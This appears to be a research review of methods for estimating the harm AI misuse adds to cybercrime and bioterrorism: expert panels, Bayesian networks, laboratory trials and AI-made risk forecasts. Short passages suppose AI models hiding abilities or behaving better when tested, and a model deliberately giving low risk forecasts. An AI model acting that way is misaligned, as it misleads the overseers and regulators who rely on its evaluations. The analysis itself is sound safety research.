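The first of the six steps in SaferAI's method is choosing which scenarios to model. The researchers listed types of attacker, target and attack, considered how they could combine, and refined the list with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power stations. They also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine that remained are not a fair sample of all cybercrime.

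The second step is to break each scenario down into the factors of the formula. SaferAI divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", or aims, such as gaining access to a network. The researchers left out any tactic whose failure would not clearly stop the attack. They also treated some preparation, such as researching targets, as certain to succeed, because an attacker who fails at it never launches an attack. If AI improves this preparation, they have to count the benefit as a higher chance of success in later steps.

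The third part of the estimate is the baseline, a world in which criminals get little or no help from AI. SaferAI estimated it from police and government reports, security companies' data, news coverage and past cases, and had an expert review each model. Much of the data was two or three years old, which helped in one respect, because few criminals were using AI then. But attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often don't disclose attacks. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unaided attacks to become scarce as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, so researchers may have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited participants.

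The fourth step is to choose indicators, meaning measurements of an AI system from which experts can infer its effect on each factor. SaferAI considered 24 cybersecurity tests and used two. Cybench has 40 security puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI used the hardest version of BountyBench, in which the AI has to find the flaw. Neither test measures persuasion, although tricking an employee and getting a victim to pay both depend on it.

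Placing an AI system on these scales was awkward. The best system with published results on BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, had found five flaws. SaferAI ranked them 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest flaws add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to find those 14 and nothing harder. It had actually found only two of them, along with three much harder ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the procedure imperfect, and the study's "state of the art" level depends on it.

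Fifth, experts estimate each factor for AI systems of increasing ability. For example, they might estimate how many gangs would carry out this kind of attack if criminals had an AI that could solve a certain puzzle and every easier one. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed one another's reasoning online, led by skilled forecasters, and revised their estimates alone. Researchers call this kind of procedure a Delphi study.

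The ransomware scenario for small firms had ten factors and five levels of difficulty on each test, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. This took so much time that the nine experts covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts, which were copies of a language model playing different specialists.

The last step combines the experts' estimates. SaferAI did this with Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Multiplying only the best guesses would hide the uncertainty, and multiplying everyone's highest values would assume that everything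 goes wrong at once.

To draw these values, the computer needs a curve that shows how likely each one is. For probabilities, SaferAI fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a related curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

A long upper tail therefore raises the mean, even if the most likely value stays the same.

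*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives an example of the kind of claim that could result: if a model scores above a certain level on a test, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". The 90% is the estimators' confidence about the average annual damage. It differs from the chance that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion, which also depends on luck.

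### What the nine scenarios showed

SaferAI estimated risk at the baseline, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task used in the study. It assumed that the October 2025 AI could solve about half of Cybench.

| Attack | Attacker | Target | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Higher |
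| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| Overloading of online services | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecom companies | Higher |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small and medium firms | Higher |
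| Ransomware | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large companies | Lower |
| Sabotage | A leading cyber-capable institution | A regional electricity company | Higher |
| Sabotage | A leading cyber-capable institution | A large electricity company | Higher |
| Espionage | A leading state's top cyber unit | A weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The amateur's phishing showed the largest relative increase. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Otherwise, there was no clear pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones.

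The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts' reason for them was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if no one predicts less harm. Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million. The formula for the mean gives an average of $2.4 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely ransom to $1.1 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the average falls to $1.1 million, less than half the baseline, even though the expert predicted a slight rise. SaferAI found that the same effect lowered individual factors in three of the scenarios where total risk rose, so those increases may be too small.

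The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change, using the Shapley value, which can also divide responsibility for added risk between companies. Because the formula multiplies its factors, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, attempts and success would each account for about 34% of the change, and attackers and damage for about 16% each. In SaferAI's results, no factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, because the simulated experts predicted that extra attacks would need more infrastructure and attract the police.

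Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would let criminals move up to bigger victims. There was little sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of gangs attacking small firms grew but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For sabotage, the number of attackers targeting large electricity companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, mainly at the highest level of AI ability, but their successes increased less.

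Estimated risk was significantly higher again for AI that could solve every task. The simulated experts often described a bottleneck that would suddenly disappear. In the scenario with a large electricity company, they judged that the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system at the top of the scale probably could. The scale has no harder tasks, so a more capable system would get the same estimate as one that could only just solve them all.

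### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing each step. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Their estimates of quantities also diverged more as the tasks got harder.

Much of the argument was about criminals rather than AI. Some experts thought that AI would bring in few new gangs, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted. LockBit, once the most active operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, particularly in countries with weak policing. Sceptics replied that victims take a threat seriously only if they recognise the name behind it. The experts agreed that AI could speed up the slow technical work, but disagreed about whether gangs would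 want to use the time saved for more attacks and risk drawing attention to themselves.

Getting the victim to pay was among the most disputed steps in the attack, and a higher score on Cybench would not resolve the disagreements. Nobody could say with much confidence whether an AI that is excellent at hacking would also be good at negotiating. One argument was that these skills tended to improve together in earlier models, but newer training methods can produce a model that is much better at technical work and hardly better at writing. Another was that the outcome depends mostly on the victim's policy and on professional negotiators.

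SaferAI also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's gave wider uncertainty ranges, as they usually should when everyone has the same information. The researchers measured this with a correlation, for which 1 would mean that the experts furthest from the group always gave the widest ranges and 0 would mean no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. Some experts also appeared to make mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, seemingly without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

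For total risk, the human experts' average was above the middle half of their distribution, which can happen when a few possible values are very high. If the added harm is $100 million in eight out of ten draws and $2 billion in the other two, the average is $480 million but the median is $100 million. A regulator with a cap of $200 million would reject the model if it used the average and approve it if it used the median.

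### Experts simulated by a language model

SaferAI created its simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a specialist in network defence, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. The model had to break each test task down into steps, consider how an AI that could do the task would affect attackers, and give an estimate with a range. A human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

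The ransomware scenario for small firms allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Three of the formula's four factors are quantities, so these differences compound. For example, halving the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage reduces the estimated harm to one eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large.

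SaferAI concludes that its simulated estimates may be systematically too low, including those for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. This conclusion assumes that the human experts were more accurate, but nobody has yet checked either set of estimates against real attacks.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did, but this gives little reassurance because all five were the same language model. They were less consistent in one respect, sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI that could do a harder task, even though the instructions said it could do all the easier tasks too. SaferAI tried a second round, as in a human Delphi study, but the estimates did not noticeably improve.

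*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls its exact numbers illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them at this stage. It says they are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to prioritise. That seems right for large differences between scenarios, but the two decreases suggest that even the direction of a change can depend on how wide a range a language model gives.

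The figures also leave out the effect of safeguards. Every attacker is assumed to have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined criminals can still get around most safeguards or use an open model. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the invented example, if safeguards kept the AI's help from three quarters of the attackers, the yearly harm would fall from $324 million to $156 million. AI would then add $56 million instead of $224 million, and the model would satisfy a cap of $100 million. The risk models also leave out defenders' responses to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it faster.

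### A network of causes

The Berkeley proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, includes defences in its model from the start. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing influences another. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When someone enters new evidence at one node, the computer updates the probabilities at the others.

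The researchers start with a sample threshold written in words. A model crosses it if its knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats people face. They admit that this threshold has some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds, and rely on the network to make it measurable. They divide the threshold into six areas of attackers' work, choose social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack), and narrow that to phishing.

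The case study then gathers evidence on each side. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written without human help. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for traditional phishing emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. The researchers treat this as possible evidence for a node on attack volume, but ChatGPT came out nearly halfway through that period, so AI can account for only part of the rise.

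The researchers use this evidence to draw up candidate nodes, such as how well the AI writes, how credible the email is, how skilled the attacker is, how often filters catch the email and how fast defenders adapt. A small example shows how such nodes work together, using click rates from the experiment and invented figures for the rest.

| | Crude email | Convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past the filter | 30% | 50% |
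| Chance that the employee then clicks | 12% | 54% |

Suppose 20% of an attacker's emails are convincing without AI, and 80% with it. The chance that an email leads to a click is the sum of two terms, one for crude emails and one for convincing ones. Each term multiplies that type's share of emails by its chance of passing the company's filter and its chance of being clicked if it does. Without AI, the total is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.54, or about 8%. With AI, it is about 22%. If the company then installs a better filter that lets only 10% of convincing emails through, the total falls to about 5%, lower than before attackers had AI.

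The network can also be used to infer causes from an outcome. If half of all phishing emails come from attackers who use AI, and an employee clicks on one, the chance that the attacker used AI rises from 50% to 73%. The Berkeley researchers want to use this reasoning to find which combinations of events would be most likely to lead to a breach of the threshold. By changing one node at a time, they could also see which advance in AI would be most dangerous, or which defence would reduce the risk most.

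A single node can combine expert opinion with data. The researchers suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary dataset, whose size depends on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert expects half of employees to click, and is as confident as if they had seen results from 20 emails. A company then sends 80 test emails and gets 16 clicks. The combined estimate is 10 + 16 clicks out of 100 emails, or 26%. As more data comes in, the expert's estimate affects the result less.

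The case study ends with an illustrative network whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. To reach the sample threshold, the network would also need to cover what happens after the employee opens the email, the other five areas of attackers' work, and the point at which a change in attackers' methods becomes intolerable. The researchers imagine a final node with states such as "Low", "High" and "Intolerable", but they leave it to society to decide where "Intolerable" begins. They conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning a model's test results into probabilities. SaferAI used its experts' judgement for this step.

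### What each method is good for

The two proposals overlap, since SaferAI also represents each of its scenarios as a Bayesian network, though a simple one used only to calculate the chance of a successful attack and the resulting harm. The Berkeley researchers prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs a lot of historical data, but SaferAI ran its simulations largely on ranges given by experts and a language model.

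SaferAI's method is more developed, and it is the better choice for checking expected harm against a cap. Its results are in dollars per year, so a regulator can compare fraud with sabotage and see which factor drives each increase. A fuller network is better for questions about interactions, such as whether a new email filter would cancel out an improvement in AI's writing. The network should also be easier to keep up to date, as long as someone keeps supplying the evidence.

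That flexibility requires many probability estimates. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts will have seen few of these in practice. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, as Jackson and colleagues point out, which is a problem when attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

A regulator could not use either method as published to determine whether a model satisfies the cap of 0.5 percentage points, because SaferAI estimates average losses and the Berkeley case study stops at an opened email. A regulator could combine them, using a network to estimate how often attacks succeed against current defences and a separate model to estimate how many of those successes cause at least $1 billion of damage. The result would still depend heavily on the second estimate, for which there is very little data.

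Some researchers avoid precise probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands. This requires less precision from experts, but a band that spans a factor of ten cannot distinguish an added risk of 0.2 points from one of 0.9. Rodriguez and colleagues studied the cost of attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, identified the steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much cheaper AI makes those steps. Costs may be easier to estimate than probabilities, but someone still has to judge how many more attacks will follow when costs fall.

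For biological weapons, where there are few past attacks to study, Halstead and Righetti have estimated conditional risks. For example, they ask how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous pathogen. A developer could then test experimentally whether its model has that effect. SaferAI intends its method to cover cybercrime, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but not diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

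Jackson and colleagues, who include members of both the SaferAI and Berkeley teams, held a workshop with 22 experts on open questions. They report no consensus on which kind of model suits which danger, and warn that results are hard to compare when two groups model the same scenario differently. If a regulator lets developers choose their own methods, and one reports an added risk of 0.3 points and another reports 0.6, the regulator may be unable to tell whether the second system is more dangerous.

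## How far the estimates can be trusted

Two developers that report added risks of 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points may both be wrong, possibly in the same direction. Some errors in a risk model lower the estimate and others raise it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Jackson and colleagues discussed most of these errors with the 22 experts at their workshop, which focused on catastrophic misuse of AI and some forms of losing control of it.

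### Which way the errors push

A risk model covers only the attacks that its builders thought of and had time to model. Suppose the modelled attacks add 0.3 points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss, and attacks that nobody modelled add another 0.4. The AI system then adds 0.7 points in total, which is over a cap of 0.5, but the estimate is under it. The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound can justify rejecting a system but not approving one. Nobody has an objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough, and for loss of control there are no past disasters to start the list from.

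Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack can also give too low a figure. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about 3% of the time when the steps are independent (0.5⁵), but 50% of the time when they all succeed or fail together. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified for AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

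The error can be large even if the steps are only partly linked. Suppose half of the attackers have an AI that gives them a 90% chance at each of the five steps, and the other half have one that gives them 10%. The average at each step is still 50%, but the attack now works about 30% of the time, more than nine times as often as it would if the steps were independent. Experts can avoid the mistake if, as in SaferAI's models, they estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. The right figure for the second step would then be 82%, since an attacker who got through the first step probably has the better AI. Giving that answer takes some discipline, because half of all attackers would fail the step. Modelling the links directly is laborious, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten inputs has 45.

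Test scores overstate the danger if the test is simpler than real life, with a clear goal and no one working against the model. They understate it if the model already solves every task, or if the testers didn't know how to bring out its full ability. Workshop participants also worried that models may notice when they are being tested. If a model then hides an ability, or behaves better than it would with real users, the estimate will be too low, and running more tests of the same kind won't fix it.

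Most risk models also describe a single attack on fixed defences. Real defenders fix software and retrain their staff, so a model that leaves this out, as SaferAI's do, will tend to overstate the harm. But attackers also adapt, sometimes within hours during a single attack, and leaving that out tends to understate the harm. Modellers could include both sides' changes, which would mean guessing many more inputs, or keep the model simple and replace it often. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up with new risks.

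Records of past incidents have their own bias. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. An analyst who counts only the cases these databases attribute to AI will underestimate its contribution.

### Why experience can't settle it

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but records of a rare catastrophe would take far too long to build up. If the probability of a catastrophe is p a year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, an assessor would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. If p were 0.1% or more, a run that long would have at most a 5% chance of happening (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

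A cap of 0.5 percentage points on added risk is even harder to check, because it limits the difference between two probabilities. A statistician would need about 14,000 years of records from a world with the AI system, and another 14,000 from a world without it, to have an 80% chance of telling a yearly probability of 2.5% from one of 2%. A decade of real records would be almost useless, because the chance of seeing no billion-dollar attack in ten years is 82% if the yearly probability is 2%, and 78% if it is 2.5%.

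Smaller harms leave records, so modellers can test whether their model would have predicted last year's ransomware losses. Even this test is difficult because, as workshop participants pointed out, sources disagree widely about the damage. A model that predicts thousands of small thefts correctly may still be badly wrong about the rare attack that does a thousand times as much damage.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

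### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. For the imaginary criminals whose successful attacks rose from 20 to 54 a year, the added risk was 0.34 percentage points if one success in 10,000 did $1 billion of damage, and ten times that if one in 1,000 did. Raising their success rate with AI from 3% to 3.5% would only increase the lower figure to 0.43 points. Whether the added risk stays under a cap of 0.5 points therefore depends on how often a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and an assessor should spend most of the research budget on that question. However, sensitivity analysis can't reveal an attack that the model leaves out, because there is no input to change.

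Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models of the same danger on different assumptions. Assessors can have more confidence in results that agree, and can use disagreements to find which assumption matters. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but both show one safeguard preventing more harm than another. That is enough to choose between the safeguards, but it doesn't help much in applying a cap on added risk. If one model puts the added risk at 0.1 points and the other at 2, a regulator with a limit of 0.5 still doesn't know whether to allow the release.

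Weather forecasters combine their models by giving more weight to the ones that have predicted well, which they can check against new weather every day. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between these models is also weaker evidence that they are right if their builders consulted the same few experts.

A third remedy is for modellers to list every assumption with the evidence for it, and to revise the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for an annual review.

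Researchers can also test parts of a risk model. If experts estimate that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure, researchers can recruit novices and compare their success rates with and without AI. Biology is a good example because it has both detailed forecasts and a fairly large experiment.

### Forecasts of epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, by accident or on purpose, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how those estimates would change under various conditions.

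| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with stronger safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The experts rated an AI that scores well on a test as slightly more dangerous than one that lets half of non-experts make a virus. They may have taken the score as a sign of much wider abilities, or the estimates may be too rough for the difference to mean anything.

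Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, then tested OpenAI's o3 model with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' conditional forecast now implied a risk of 1.5%, which is 1.2 points above their baseline and more than twice the increase that a cap of 0.5 points would allow.

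GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result with a simple model built from past cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. But Righetti worked on both projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

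The individual estimates behind the medians vary enormously. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a nearly identical question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the 77 forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The lowest quarter therefore put the total risk, including any contribution from AI, at no more than a hundredth of the 0.5-point cap.

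These forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists. If the earlier experts had been right about how much that test mattered, the new median should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that people may take a warning sign less seriously once it has appeared. That is a problem for anyone who plans to set a threshold using conditional forecasts.

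### What laboratory trials can show

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of an experiment by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

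Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The forecasters' median predictions had been 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters came closest with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, but the result gives some reason to doubt risk models that rely on specialists to estimate how much AI helps.

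The trial doesn't establish that AI made no difference. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the results suggested that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a higher share of people completed the step with AI than without it.

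Other studies' results range from no effect to a large one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of these studies, shown here with the Active Site trial.

| Study | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| Anthropic's laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 people | No evidence of an effect |
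| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to tell |
| Biology tasks on a computer, 2026 | 57 novices | Answers about four times as accurate |
| Active Site's laboratory trial, 2026 | 153 novices | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

A modeller who assumed from the computer tasks that AI makes novices four times as successful would estimate a far higher risk than one who used the factor of 1.4 from the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing these figures directly and recommends measuring planning, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

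Companies still use the cheaper kind of study. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people spent five hours writing plans for a laboratory project, half with the company's Beam model and half with a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection notes that the results aren't statistically significant and that the study didn't test whether the plans would work. Because it compared Beam with another model, the study also couldn't detect help that both models give.

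Even a perfect trial would test only one part of a risk model. Active Site's trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to get help, so people who are better at using AI might gain more from it. The trial also provides no direct evidence about experts. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Most of them evidently thought that a lack of laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles to an attack.

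Few forecasters changed their estimates of the risk dramatically after seeing the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of this agreement may be conformity.

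Results like these also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The trial had counted 56 people with AI as succeeding at a planning step that requires no manual skill. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked, and the AI models had frequently given wrong advice. That advice may therefore have caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical experience. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

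Repeating the trial would be slow, however. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind it. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model, but only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with open weights.

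### How likely is the worst case?

Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and estimates of the risk differ widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts on its regular panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). He also said that current risks are low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

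The gap is wider than it first appears, because anything that kills everyone also kills 10% of people, and the next decade ends well before 2050. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger should therefore put the chance of the panel's catastrophe by 2050 at more than 10%, while the panel put it at 2%.

Other surveys cover much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, counting $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. By one estimate, cybercrime already does about $500 billion of damage a year. With so low a threshold, the result is less close to Hubinger's view than it sounds.

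Individual researchers disagree by even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, said 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concluded in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to make such estimates. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and forecasters can get almost any answer by choosing what to compare it with. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike,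 but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but a good record of forecasting ordinary events is weak evidence that someone can judge extremely unlikely ones.

A forecaster can have an excellent score and still be wildly wrong about rare catastrophes. The usual measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between a forecast and what happened. Over many questions, saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens the score by an average of 0.01 per question. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.01% worsens it by only about 0.0001, although that forecast is a hundred times too high.

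Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government needs to justify restrictions with reasons that citizens can accept, and that a guess about the risk of extinction is not such a reason. They preferred policies that do some good even if that risk is negligible.

One reply is that governments still make a judgement about the risk when they refuse to state a number. A government that lets companies build more powerful systems is acting as if the risk is low enough. The proposed alternative, to allow only policies that would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were 0.01%, has the same problem. A long pause in AI development would look wasteful at 0.01% and worthwhile at 10%. The rule rejects the pause in both cases, so in practice it leads to the policy that people who think the risk is tiny would choose.

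Very rough estimates can also be enough to tell whether AI would break some limits. The panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is tens of thousands of times Stuart Russell's proposed limit of 1 in 100 million a year, so AI would break that limit even if loss of control were only a small part of the panel's figure. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a decade is less than 0.1% a month, well within the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% per company per month. The disagreement between Hubinger and the panel matters for limits that lie between Russell's and the AI Futures Project's.

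The objection is also weaker for smaller harms, because analysts have records of large cyberattacks and can run experiments on phishing or laboratory skills. Jackson and colleagues say risk assessment should give people enough information to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and doesn't have to predict the future perfectly. That standard is fair for cybercrime. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about evidence still holds for extinction, since none of these replies helps a regulator find out whether the panel or Hubinger is closer to the truth.

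### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

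AI forecasters don't get tired, so the institute can ask them about many more outcomes than it could ask a human panel, and update the answers as events change. They are also good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But a good score is no better evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes for an AI than it is for a person.

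Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the forecasters are the same kind of system they are assessing. AI models learn from text that includes published expert forecasts, which may partly explain why AIRO's 0.47% is close to the expert panel's 0.3%. Counting the two estimates as independent would therefore be a mistake.

A more capable model might also recognise that its answer could affect how people regulate AI. If its goals conflicted with theirs, it could deliberately give a low figure. Using models from several companies offers some protection, but those companies train on much of the same text. The forecast from Opus 5 is a fifth of the one from GPT-6 Astra, but the gap doesn't show whether either model is biased, since two honest models could also disagree. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining AI estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers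 may be reluctant to trust a machine even when it is accurate.

AIRO may be more useful for tracking changes in risk than for measuring its level. When the institute told each model to assume faster AI progress over the next six months, near the upper end of the model's own forecast, the median forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A regulator could watch the dashboard for sudden jumps. But the institute picks the forecasters from the most capable models available, so a jump could also result from adding a new model that gives higher risk forecasts.

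### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators had a similar argument about their estimates in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its executive summary concluded that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

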